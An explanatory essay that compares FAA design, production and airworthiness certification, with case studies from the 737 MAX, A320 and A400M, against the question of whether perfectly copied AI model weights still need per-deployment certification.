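# Design and Unit Certification When AI Model Weights Copy Perfectly

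## What does each of aviation's certificates check?

Aircraft certification is how a government decides that an aircraft may fly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives three separate approvals. It approves an aircraft's design once, with a type certificate; a manufacturer's system for building aircraft to that design, with a production certificate; and each finished aircraft, with an airworthiness certificate. The certification requirement dates from the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and the first civil aircraft to pass, in March 1927, was an open-cockpit biplane named the Airster, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998).

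A government could borrow this scheme to license advanced AI models, but models can be copied more exactly than aircraft can be built. Aircraft built from the same drawings always differ slightly, and occasionally one is missing a bolt. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, which computers can copy exactly. One could therefore argue that an AI licence needs only the first of the three approvals, the one for the design, because there would be no individual units left to inspect. The strength of that argument depends on what the production and airworthiness certificates are for.

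Conformity means that a particular unit matches its approved design. A design defect is a fault in the design, so every conforming unit has it. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design in some units but not others.

### Approving the design

Congress created the three certificates in section 44704 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. The FAA's detailed rules are in Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the current text is online in the eCFR as *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*.

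To get a type certificate, a manufacturer submits its type design to the FAA, together with test reports and calculations. The type design is the data that defines the product, including drawings, specifications, dimensions, materials, manufacturing processes, and certain mandatory maintenance limits, such as when to replace a part. The FAA examines all this and must make two findings (§ 21.21). The first is that the design and the product meet the published safety standards, or that something else makes up for any shortfall. The second, broader finding is that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. If a design has a novel feature that the standards do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it (§ 21.16).

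For most airplanes, the test flights that establish reliability take at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft (§ 21.35). The National Research Council gave the goal behind this testing as no more than one failure per billion flight hours for each safety-critical system.

Repeating this for every aircraft that leaves the factory would be too expensive, and § 21.31(e) makes it unnecessary. It requires the type design to include any other data "necessary to allow, by comparison, the determination of the airworthiness" of later products of the same type. The FAA determines once, at great expense, whether the design is safe. For every later aircraft, it can do a much easier check of whether the aircraft matches that design. The FAA's confidence in the thousandth aircraft therefore depends entirely on the original finding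 about the design and the comparison.

Even the original tests of a design require comparing the aircraft with that design. Before the FAA will test an aircraft, the applicant ordinarily has to show that its materials, parts and assembly match the type design, and may not then change anything until the FAA receives the aircraft (§ 21.33). If the aircraft differed from the type design, a successful test would be evidence about a design other than the one under review.

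### Approving the factory and the aircraft

Under the U.S. Code, a production certificate authorizes "the production of a duplicate" of something that already has a type certificate. The FAA issues it after finding that the duplicate will conform. Only a company with rights to the approved design can apply. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the applicant must set up and document a quality system, covering everything from the control of drawings and suppliers to the handling of rejected parts, and the FAA audits that system before issuing the certificate.

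This process does not recheck whether the design is safe, so a flawlessly run factory can still build faithful copies of a dangerous airplane.

The airworthiness certificate belongs to one particular aircraft, which must conform to its type certificate and be in a condition for safe operation. An aircraft that matched its drawings at delivery may later become unsafe because of corrosion or a bird strike. A standard airworthiness certificate has no fixed term, but it therefore stays in effect only as long as the aircraft's maintenance and alterations follow the rules (§ 21.181). Conformity at the factory bears most directly on copying, while the condition requirement concerns what happens to a unit afterwards.

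The rules on transfer show what each certificate is attached to. A company may sell its type certificate or license it to another manufacturer (§ 21.47), since a design is information and can move between firms. It may not transfer a production certificate (§ 21.144), because the FAA approved that organisation and its procedures. An airworthiness certificate goes with the aircraft to the next owner (§ 21.179).

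Section 21.183 connects the certificates. Under paragraph (a), the applicant for a new aircraft built under a production certificate is entitled to an airworthiness certificate "without further showing", except that the FAA may inspect the aircraft. Under paragraph (b), a manufacturer with a type certificate but no production certificate must sign a statement of conformity for each aircraft, and the FAA must inspect each one and find that it conforms and is safe to operate before issuing an airworthiness certificate. The FAA describes this as a heavier burden on its limited staff. Unless it authorises otherwise, it stops doing these inspections six months after it issues the type certificate, by which time the manufacturer should have a production certificate.

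The FAA can inspect every aircraft, or it can closely examine the manufacturer's production system and then mostly rely on the manufacturer's assurance that each aircraft conforms. The manufacturer must still check each aircraft that qualifies "without further showing." The holder of a production certificate must flight-test each aircraft it builds, unless it exports the aircraft unassembled (§ 21.137), and it is responsible for the conformity of every aircraft it presents (§ 21.146). Under the U.S. Code, a holder that knowingly presents a nonconforming aircraft faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000,000 for each one. The production certificate therefore moves most of the inspection of units from the government to the manufacturer. The US Supreme Court described the arrangement similarly in a 1984 opinion that the National Research Council quotes, saying that manufacturers and operators have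 the duty to make aircraft conform and the FAA polices them.

### Changing an approved design

Manufacturers keep changing their designs throughout production, usually to cut costs or improve performance, and § 21.93 classifies these changes as minor or major. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, apart from some separate categories for noise, emissions and fuel efficiency.

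Whether a change is major or minor depends on its effect, not on how much of the drawing changes. A very small edit to a flight-control program could be major, while moving every cup holder in the cabin is minor. For a minor change, the manufacturer can use an approval method that the FAA has accepted in advance. In most cases, according to the National Research Council, the person who signs is one of the manufacturer's own engineers acting on the FAA's behalf. For a major change, the applicant must supply data and show that the change and every area it affects comply with the rules (§ 21.97).

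An aircraft type may be decades old, and standards have changed over that time, so the FAA must also determine which year's standards apply to a change. Broadly, the applicant may keep to older standards if the FAA finds the change "not to be significant" (§ 21.101). A change is automatically significant if it abandons the general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates assumptions that the original certification relied on. A change of the second kind can undermine the FAA's reasons for approving the aircraft even if the aircraft looks the same.

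The holder of a type certificate who makes a major change to the design may have the original certificate amended or apply for a supplemental type certificate. Anyone else must apply for a supplemental one (§ 21.113). A typical applicant is a workshop that converts passenger aircraft to carry cargo. The supplemental certificate consists of the FAA's approval of the change plus the type certificate already issued (§ 21.117), so the applicant must show that the modification and its effects on the rest of the aircraft meet the requirements, but doesn't have to prove the whole design again.

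The largest changes fall under § 21.19, which requires a new type certificate if a manufacturer wants to alter the design, weight or engine power so much that the FAA would have to check compliance almost from scratch. The threshold is high enough that manufacturers commonly stretch a fuselage or fit new engines and add the result to the old certificate as a derivative model. The National Research Council notes that they need not repeat earlier analyses and tests that still apply. Boeing has expanded the 737 line in this way. On August 3, 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) announced an amended type certificate for the latest variant, the 737 MAX-7, along with an updated production limitation record, which is the list, attached to a production certificate, of the models that the holder may build. A new variant needs both documents because the first approves the altered design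 and the second permits the factory to duplicate it.

### Two faults in the Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX family also supplies a design defect and a manufacturing defect that investigators have studied closely.

The design defect was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of flight-control software. It automatically pushed the airplane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the airplane was close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people aboard.

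Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes one of them: MCAS "was designed to rely on a single AOA" sensor. AOA stands for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. AIN (2019) reported that one false reading was enough to trigger the software, which sent the airplane into a steep dive from which the crew did not recover.

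Type certification should have caught MCAS's reliance on one sensor, which was part of the approved software. An inspector checking the Lion Air jet against its drawings at the factory would have found that its software matched the approved version, and a production audit would have found nothing wrong either. Only someone examining the design could have objected, and that part of the process was weak. Boeing altered MCAS during certification and communicated key changes poorly, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. Reuters reported in October 2019 that a panel of international regulators commissioned by the FAA found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the agency.

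The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported, however, that the sensor on the Lion Air jet was a replacement, and that whoever supplied or fitted it had not calibrated it properly. So a fault in one unit set off the fault in the design. As I understand such rules, this does not shift the blame away from the type certificate, since sensors fail and a safe design has to allow for that.

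The FAA's remedy for the 737 MAX covered both the design and each airplane. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the agency required four design changes for the whole type before the MAX could return to service. It also required operators to test the sensor system and fly a readiness flight on each airplane.

The manufacturing defect came to light on January 5, 2024, when a panel blew out of the left side of the cabin on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The plane, a 737-9, had been in service for eight weeks. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where airlines that install more seats need an emergency exit. Four bolts are supposed to stop the plug from sliding upward and out of its fittings, and all four were missing.

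The National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the airplane back through the factory. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, recorded closing the plug in July 2023, a step that included installing the bolts. On September 1, Boeing staff in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets beside it. Boeing personnel opened the plug for the repair on September 18, which required removing the bolts. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection after the plug was back in place, but nobody created the record. Someone had closed the plug by the next evening, and a photograph that staff exchanged at about 6:39 p.m. shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. The one worker who usually handled such plugs was on leave both days.

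The accident airplane departed from its type design, but the design itself did not fail. The FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s until operators had checked their door plugs, and every airplane inspected had its bolts and matched the design.

The quality system required for a production certificate should have caught this fault, because its purpose is to stop nonconforming airplanes from leaving the factory. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for its parts-removal process, and that the FAA's ineffective surveillance contributed. Compliance problems with the removal instructions went back at least ten years. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, but did not specifically cite those instructions in any of them.

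Strictly, the airplane was not entitled to an airworthiness certificate, because it did not conform to its design. But an inspection of the finished airplane would probably have missed the fault. By September 20 the cabin wall panels covered the plug, and an inspector would have had to remove the panels and insulation to check the bolts. Flying the airplane would not have exposed the fault quickly either, because the plug crept upward by fractions of an inch and held through 154 flights. Some defects are visible only during the work, which is a good reason to certify the process as well as the product.

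Boeing and Spirit responded to the manufacturing defect with a design change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that they had begun redesigning the plug to stay in place even with the bolts missing. A design change can make an airplane more tolerant of factory mistakes, just as the MCAS fix made it more tolerant of bad sensors. The two kinds of defect are still distinct, because the Alaska Airlines airplane did not match its type design, while the MCAS airplanes matched theirs and the design itself was at fault.

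### The parts of a running AI model

To ask the same question about AI, we need to know what to compare. A model in use has several parts, and only some of them are in the weights file, which can be copied perfectly.

Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well, and the developer then saves them as a file. To write an answer, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two copies of the weights are bit-identical if they agree in every binary digit. One can check this by comparing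 the files' hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes.

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. But 4 bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the software has to round each weight to one of them.

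The serving stack is everything that runs the model for users: the chips, the numerical routines that do the arithmetic on them, the inference software that runs the trained model, and the routing that sends each request to a machine. A large service may spread its requests over thousands of chips of more than one kind.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's input. An airline might instruct a model to discuss only bookings and baggage, and the customer would normally never see the instruction. Safeguards are filters, classifiers and access rules placed around a model to block dangerous uses. A classifier is often a second, smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, such as those about making a nerve agent. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it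 can act as an agent. In a programming agent, the scaffolding runs the code the model has written and returns the error messages so that the model can try again.

A configuration is the full combination of weights, precision, serving stack, system prompt, safeguards and scaffolding. A deployment is one running installation of a model in a given configuration. Two companies can download the same weights, confirm with a hash that their copies are bit-identical, and run them in configurations that share little else.

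## Why would perfect copying leave unit certificates with nothing to check?

The argument that perfectly copied AI models need no unit certification has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unit certification exists to catch departures from an approved design.
2. Copying a weights file produces no departures.
3. Whatever a regulator has found out about a design also holds for any unit that matches it.
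4. Therefore one approval of the design covers every copy, and a certificate for an individual copy would have nothing to check.

Aviation regulators already accept that findings about a design carry over to matching units, which is the point of § 21.31(e). Establishing that an aircraft matches its design takes inspectors and extensive paperwork, and the process sometimes fails, as it did with the four missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines jet. For a weights file, it takes minutes to compute a hash and compare it with the approved file's hash. The production certificate also looks redundant, because its purpose is to make matching units likely and copying seems to guarantee them.

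### A precedent in medical software

The nearest regulatory precedent comes from medical devices. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how manufacturers should show that the software in a device meets its specifications and its users' needs. The FDA says that the quality of hardware depends heavily on how well the factory makes it, while the quality of software depends mainly on design and development, because software manufacturing "consists of reproduction that can be easily verified". A company can make thousands of copies that work exactly like the original, so the hard part is getting the original right. The FDA adds that software doesn't wear out.

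The comparison still holds because FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, first issued in September 2025, replaced only the older guidance's chapter on software used to run factories and quality systems.

The FDA's recall figures fit this account. The agency analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software. In 192 of these, or about four in five, a change made to the software after its initial production and distribution had introduced the defect. Copying then spread the faulty version to every device that received the update.

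In a newer and much larger count, some software recalls came from steps after design. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 43,100 recalls by recorded root cause. All of them involved devices that had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which is for devices similar to ones already on sale. Software was the root cause of 3,715 recalls, and 3,103 of these came under software design. Another 93 came under software in the environment where people used it, and 111 came under "software manufacturing or software deployment". Those 111, roughly 3% of the software recalls, came from steps that the FDA had described as a minimal concern.

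Only 283 of the 3,715 carried a label for a software change, far below the four in five that the FDA had found. The counts probably differ because a root-cause label records the kind of mistake, while the FDA had asked when the mistake was introduced. A faulty update can easily be labelled as bad software design. Chen and colleagues also looked separately at 162 recalls of devices that use AI. Of these, 75 had software causes, none of them in manufacturing or deployment. This supports the argument, though the sample is small and manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the recalls.

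In its guidance, the FDA responds to perfect copying by scrutinizing the copying less and the design more, rather than by easing regulation. Software runs different instructions depending on its input, so a fault on a rarely used branch can stay hidden until long after release, then cause a failure without the warning that a cracking part may give. A trivial edit in one place can also break something elsewhere. For these reasons, the FDA wants manufacturers to control software development more tightly than hardware development, and to re-establish that the software is valid after any change, however small.

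Some later evidence supports this suspicion of frequent changes. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. However, the modifications were to hardware as well as software, and devices that needed constant modification may have had problems from the start.

### How many copies must an inspector examine?

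The practical appeal of the argument is easiest to see in the number of inspections it saves. Suppose that 1% of the aircraft in a very large fleet have a missing bolt, and that an inspector who looks in the right place always notices. An aircraft picked at random has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that *n* inspections in a row find nothing is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad aircraft, the inspector needs

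0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

and so must examine 299 aircraft. In a fleet of exactly 1,000 with ten bad aircraft, 258 would do, because each sound one that the inspector rules out leaves fewer places for the bad ones to be. Rarer defects need more work: at one aircraft in a thousand, the figure for a very large fleet rises to 2,995.

If 299 inspections find no defects, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the fleet is defective, but still cannot be sure that any particular uninspected aircraft is free of defects.

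When the files are bit-identical, a defect in one copy is in all of them, so inspecting one copy is equivalent to inspecting them all. The inspector still has to know that the copies are identical, but hashing takes so little compute that the inspector can check every copy instead of a sample.

Testing one copy may not settle whether the design is sound. Anyone who removes the cabin wall panel can see that a bolt is missing, but a fault in a model's weights may affect only one conversation in a million. An examiner who misses it in the first copy gains nothing by giving the same test to a second. To learn more about the model, the examiner has to run different tests, or more of them, and it makes no difference whether they run on one copy or a hundred. The design is no easier to examine when copying is perfect, although each finding about it then applies to every copy.

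### What happens when every copy shares a fault?

The saving has a cost, which also comes out of simple arithmetic. Take 1,000 units, each with a 1% chance of failing during some period. On average, 10 will fail. If the failures are independent, as they roughly would be with scattered manufacturing defects, the standard deviation (a measure of how far the number typically strays from its average) is

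√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

so the number of failures will usually be somewhere between 4 and 16.

Now suppose that there is a single fault, fully shared, with a 1% chance of showing itself. Either all 1,000 units fail or none do. The average is still 10, since 1% of 1,000 is 10, but the standard deviation is now

1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99

or about 32 times as large.

| | Independent faults | One fully shared fault |
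|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 99 |
| Chance that no unit fails | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | effectively zero | 1 in 100 |

When units share a fault, a clean record is weak evidence that the fleet is safe, because a fleet with this failure rate gets through the period without a failure 99 times out of 100. If faults were independent, at least one unit would almost certainly fail, and the regulator would soon learn that something was wrong.

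Most real cases lie in between. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two units, running from 0 for independence to 1 for a fully shared fault, then the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

for *N* units that each fail with probability *p*. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation in this example from about 3 to about 10. A small shared element therefore has a large effect when there are many units, and popular AI models run in very many copies.

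The extra variance matters because harm usually grows faster than the number of failures. An airline can cover for 10 grounded aircraft with spares, and a hospital can work around one failed pump, but neither has a plan for losing all of them in the same hour. If 1,000 failures at once did exactly a hundred times as much harm as 10, the average harm would be the same in both columns, and a regulator who cared only about averages could ignore the difference. However, a shared fault is much easier to fix, because properly investigating one failure is enough to warn everybody, and the same correction works on every copy.

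A shared fault also may not show in every copy at once, because copies receive different inputs. Suppose that 1,000 copies have the same fault, and that each has an independent 1% chance per month of meeting an input that triggers it. About ten copies will fail each month, with a standard deviation of about 3. Independent defects would produce the same pattern, so an investigator could not tell from the count alone whether ten units had the fault or all of them did. Replacing missing bolts on ten aircraft stops the failures, but restarting ten failed copies of a program leaves the fault in place, and about ten of the 1,000 will fail the next month. MCAS behaved in this way. Every 737 MAX in service had it, but it took a false sensor reading to set it off, and the two crashes came more than four months apart.

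The inputs to different copies of an AI model may not stay independent either. A calendar date reaches every copy at the same moment. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past one copy can send it to all the others the same afternoon.

### Two faults in the Airbus A320

In late 2025, Airbus had to deal with a shared software fault and a scattered manufacturing fault in the same family of airliners within days of each other.

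On October 30, a JetBlue A320 cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet pitched nose-down. The movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The pitch-down probably happened as control switched from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers command the surfaces that pitch and roll the airplane. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries.

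On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) attributed the susceptibility to a software update. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a processor. To guard against this, designers of aircraft systems have several channels perform the same calculation, so that the sound channels outvote the corrupted one, and they may also write the software to keep three copies of any critical value. Daniels suspects that the updated version, L104, added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software had too little protection of its own. This is an informed guess, since US investigators had not finished their work when Daniels wrote in May 2026.

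EASA and the FAA issued emergency airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition, on the day of Airbus's announcement, before the cause was established. Airlines had to return each affected aircraft to an earlier version, L103+, before it carried passengers again. On December 1, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of the approximately 6,000 potentially affected aircraft were still waiting for the change.

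One brief incident on one airplane led to all this. The FAA's legal reasoning, given in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), was that the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop on other products of the same type design". Nobody had to examine the other aircraft to find out whether their copies of L104 had the weakness. The correction was also the same for each airplane, and the FAA estimated that it would take three hours of labour, or $255, per airplane.

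The fuselage panels were a different problem. Reuters' *Airbus prepares A320 inspections as fuselage flaw hits deliveries* (2025) described an Airbus presentation telling airlines that 628 aircraft needed inspection, 168 of them already in service. Some metal panels near the front were the wrong thickness after one of two suppliers stretched and milled them. Two weeks later Hepher (2025), also of Reuters, reported 177 aircraft in service and 451 in production. The total was still 628, so Airbus had presumably delivered nine of them in the meantime.

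Airbus expected a significant proportion of the panels to be good. But it could not trace panels individually, so inspectors had to check every aircraft on the list, according to Business Today's *Airbus flags 628 A320neo jets for checks as panel flaws threaten year-end* (2025). Airbus already knew that some panels were bad, and checking a sample would not have shown which of the remaining aircraft had them. Any repairs could take three to five weeks per aircraft, and Airbus (2025) lowered its delivery target for the year from 820 to around 790.

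The current directives on the two faults differ in scope, as expected, because the software fault belonged to a version and the panel fault to particular aircraft. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), on the software, applies to "all serial numbers" of the models it names. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0055R1* (2026), on the panels, applies only to aircraft whose serial numbers Airbus has listed. If an affected panel has had certain repairs, the airline must measure that panel's thickness.

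Even when software copies perfectly, someone has to keep track of what each unit has installed, and this matters for AI. The FAA counted 2,007 US-registered aircraft under its software directive, but only about 550 were in a configuration that might need the work. The present EASA directive forbids airlines to put the rest into that configuration. The weakness was the same wherever it existed, so nobody needed to test 2,007 copies of the software, but someone still had to establish what each aircraft had installed.

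### Do the premises hold?

Unit certification exists only partly to catch departures from the design. An airworthiness certificate also depends on the aircraft's condition, so wear, repair and alteration are all reasons to inspect an aircraft that left the factory in perfect order. With the Airbus panels, for example, EASA was concerned about panels of the wrong thickness that had also undergone certain repairs. Measurements taken at manufacture would not have been enough to judge that risk.

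Of these three, AI weights avoid only wear. A file does not corrode, and if a disk fault corrupts it, a fresh hash will reveal the damage. The hash has to be fresh because, as the JetBlue flight suggests, data can change in a computer's working memory while the stored file remains intact. But operators do repair and alter the systems that run the weights. They patch the inference software, rewrite the system prompt, or turn off a filter that customers dislike. An inspector would therefore have much to check in each deployment, even if the weights had never changed.

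The claim that copying produces no departures is much stronger. It is true of copying as a mechanical operation, and the hash catches any bit that is copied wrongly. But perfect copying doesn't ensure that somebody copied the right file. A data centre may mistakenly install a flawless copy of last month's version. A hash helps only if the regulator or developer has recorded the hash of the approved file and somebody compares the two. The 111 recalls that Chen and colleagues found under software manufacturing or deployment show that companies do get this stage wrong. The claim also covers only copies of a finished file, and leaves open whether training, which produces that file, is itself a kind of manufacture.

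The main difficulty is the claim that findings about a design hold for any unit that matches it. This is true if the unit matches in everything the findings depended on. The FAA does not accept an aircraft that matches the tested design only in its wings. A regulator who tests an AI model tests a whole configuration, and two deployments with bit-identical weights may match in only one of its six parts. They may behave differently because different chips may round the same sums differently, and a different system prompt changes the model's input.

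In writing about medical device software, the FDA remarked that thousands of copies can work exactly like the original, but it did not regard a perfect copy of the program as sufficient evidence about the device. Manufacturers of these devices usually decide what hardware the software will run on. The FDA still told them to treat software validation as part of validating the whole device, and it described testing at users' sites as a typical component.

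The argument supports only a narrower conclusion, that a separate certificate for each copy of a weights file would check nothing that a hash does not already check. This differs from aviation and would save a licensing agency a great deal of work. Extending the conclusion to deployments would require showing that the rest of the configuration is also identical everywhere or that the differences do not affect safety.

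### Sorting differences between deployments

So deployments of the same model will differ, and a regulator needs a way to decide which certificate each difference concerns. The Airbus directives suggest a test. A difference is a design difference if every deployment built to one specification shares it, and a production difference if it arises among deployments that are meant to be the same.

L104 was a design difference because every aircraft specified to have it had the same weakness. Other A320s had different software, but they followed a different specification, so they don't count against this. The thin panels were a production difference because the drawings gave one thickness and some aircraft had another.

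The same test works for AI. Suppose a developer decides to serve all its free users a version of a model quantized to 4 bits, and all its paying users the 16-bit original. Every free deployment shares the lower precision, so this is a design difference, and the regulator should ask whether anyone has examined the 4-bit version. If instead one data centre out of twenty loads an old safety classifier because an update failed, this is a production difference, because all twenty were meant to be the same. Examining the model again would not help, and someone has to find the data centre with the old classifier. An unauthorized change that an operator makes later also counts as a production difference, although in aviation it would fall under maintenance.

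Whether a difference is one of design or production does not depend on its size. Replacing half the weights in every deployment is a design difference, while a single wrong digit in one server's settings is a production difference.

The test depends on having a specification and on how much it covers. If the specification names the weights but not the chips, an inspector would find that two deployments on different chips both conform, even if one gives worse answers. The fault is in the specification, and the regulator who approved it would have to add the chips or obtain evidence that they make no difference to safety.

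## How does aviation already certify software that copies perfectly?

For decades, aviation regulators have written specifications that cover both software and the computer it runs on, and they still check individual aircraft. DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, first appeared in 1981, according to *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* by RTCA, the US standards organisation that publishes the standard. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011.

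The FAA's advisory circular *Quality Assurance of Software Used in Aircraft or Related Products* (1993) dealt directly with copying. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the agency's rules. The FAA described software production as transferring bits to tape, a disk or a memory chip, and wanted manufacturers to copy the correct version accurately. Most of the detail was about accuracy, which was a reasonable concern when an update might arrive by post on a floppy disk. Manufacturers were to duplicate software under controlled conditions, control the copying equipment, verify the result, and store, label and package the finished disks and chips properly.

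### What counts as the design of software

DO-178 sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do. A failure of Level A software could be catastrophic, while a failure of Level D software could have only minor effects. Developers must produce more evidence for higher levels.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to the agency's own staff, lists what the type design of software must contain at a minimum:

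- the requirements, which state what the software must do;
- the design description, which explains how the program is organised to do it;
- the source code, which is the program as engineers write it;
- the executable object code, which is the binary version that the aircraft's computer runs;
- the configuration index, which identifies the exact version of each item;
- the accomplishment summary, in which the developer reports how it developed and verified the software.

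Only the executable code has to go onto the aircraft. The FAA uses the rest to identify that code and judge whether it is correct. Its engineers can trace a requirement for the whole system through the software requirements, design, source code and executable code to the tests and their results. If a requirement has no code or no test, they can see which is missing.

The reviewers do this for a sample of the documents behind one design, not for a sample of the software's copies. The FAA calls sampling its primary means of assessing compliance.

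### Inspecting the copy, then the installation

The FAA nevertheless inspects the particular copy it is about to test. As with the rest of the aircraft, a successful test is evidence about the approved design only if the thing tested matches that design. The 2018 order describes two inspections.

The software part conformity inspection comes first. An FAA engineer establishes that the software complies with its type design and the developer's plans, or accepts a signed statement to that effect from an authorised engineer outside the agency. The engineer also establishes that the version going into the test is the one that passed this review. An FAA inspector then checks that:

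1. the correct build and load files came out of the developer's controlled library;
2. the developer followed the approved instructions for building the software (turning source code into executable code) and loading it;
3. the integrity checks and the part and version numbers are right in the computer that received the software;
4. the test equipment matches the approved test plan.

The second check matters because building software, unlike copying it, can produce different executable code from the same source code if somebody uses another version of the conversion program or changes its settings. The engineer therefore also has to establish that any development tools that need the FAA's acceptance have it, or at least that there is a record of their exact configuration.

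The usual integrity check is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). It treats a file's bits as one long binary number, divides that number by a fixed one using arithmetic without carrying, and keeps the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and if its remainder is different, the data changed on the way.

A 32-bit CRC has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible remainders, so a random corruption has roughly a one in 4.3 billion chance of going unnoticed. It offers little protection against sabotage, because someone who deliberately alters a file can also make it produce the same remainder.

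If the FAA is going to test the aircraft itself, on the ground or in flight, the next step is a software installation conformity inspection. It is meant to show that an approved version of the software, and the correct one for that system, loaded successfully under an approved procedure and starts properly. The inspector checks the hardware's part and serial numbers and the software version. The loading procedure must also produce an error if the hardware and software do not match.

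The inspector can watch the software load, or read the manufacturer's records if they identify the individual computer by serial number and allow the inspector to trace it to the aircraft.

Both inspections serve certification tests. Nobody carries them out again, in this form, on every aircraft that leaves the factory.

### Software on the production line

To get a production certificate, a manufacturer needs a quality system that governs series production. FAA staff evaluate applications under the agency's *Production Approval Procedures* (2025), and the agency advises manufacturers in a circular, *Production Under 14 CFR Part 21, Subparts F, G, K, and O* (2015). The circular says that software presents "unique challenges" for controlling a manufacturing process and refers developers of aircraft software to an industry standard, AS9006. It also recommends that the people responsible for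 software quality be independent enough to judge it objectively and have the authority to get faults corrected.

The circular gives more detailed advice on software that the factory uses to test its products. If a manufacturer accepts a part based on a test program that hasn't been formally released, the part should count as nonconforming until the program is approved and released. The part may be good, but the manufacturer doesn't yet have acceptable evidence that it is. Each such part should have its own serial number so that the manufacturer can find it again.

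A fatal accident in Spain involved this stage, although the aircraft was a European military transport and these FAA documents did not govern it. On May 9, 2015, an Airbus A400M crashed outside Seville a few minutes into a routine pre-delivery flight, killing four of its six crew. According to AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015), power from three of the four engines froze after takeoff, and only the fourth responded to the throttle. Fortune (2015), citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that the engine software had no known bugs and that the problem was how it was installed.

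Each engine's computer needs calibration data unique to that engine. Early in the inquiry, The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* reported that investigators were examining whether somebody had accidentally wiped this data from three engines' computers while installing the software. Reuters later saw extracts from a confidential Spanish military report that confirmed the loss. Airbus checked every A400M it had delivered and found no others with the fault.

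This was an ordinary manufacturing defect. The missing data was separate from the engine program, so comparing that program with the approved one would not by itself have exposed the defect. Airbus also could not have compared the complete contents of each engine's computer with a single master copy, because the calibration data was supposed to differ from engine to engine.

The design was also partly to blame. The pilots had no warning until the engines failed, and the engine makers had told Airbus and EASA in October 2014 that installation errors could erase this data. If the system had been designed not to start without its calibration data, the mistake would have delayed the flight rather than caused deaths.

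### Loading software in the field

Airlines also load software themselves, often without removing the computer from the aircraft. The FAA calls such software field-loadable. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an earlier version of the 2018 order, set out its approach.

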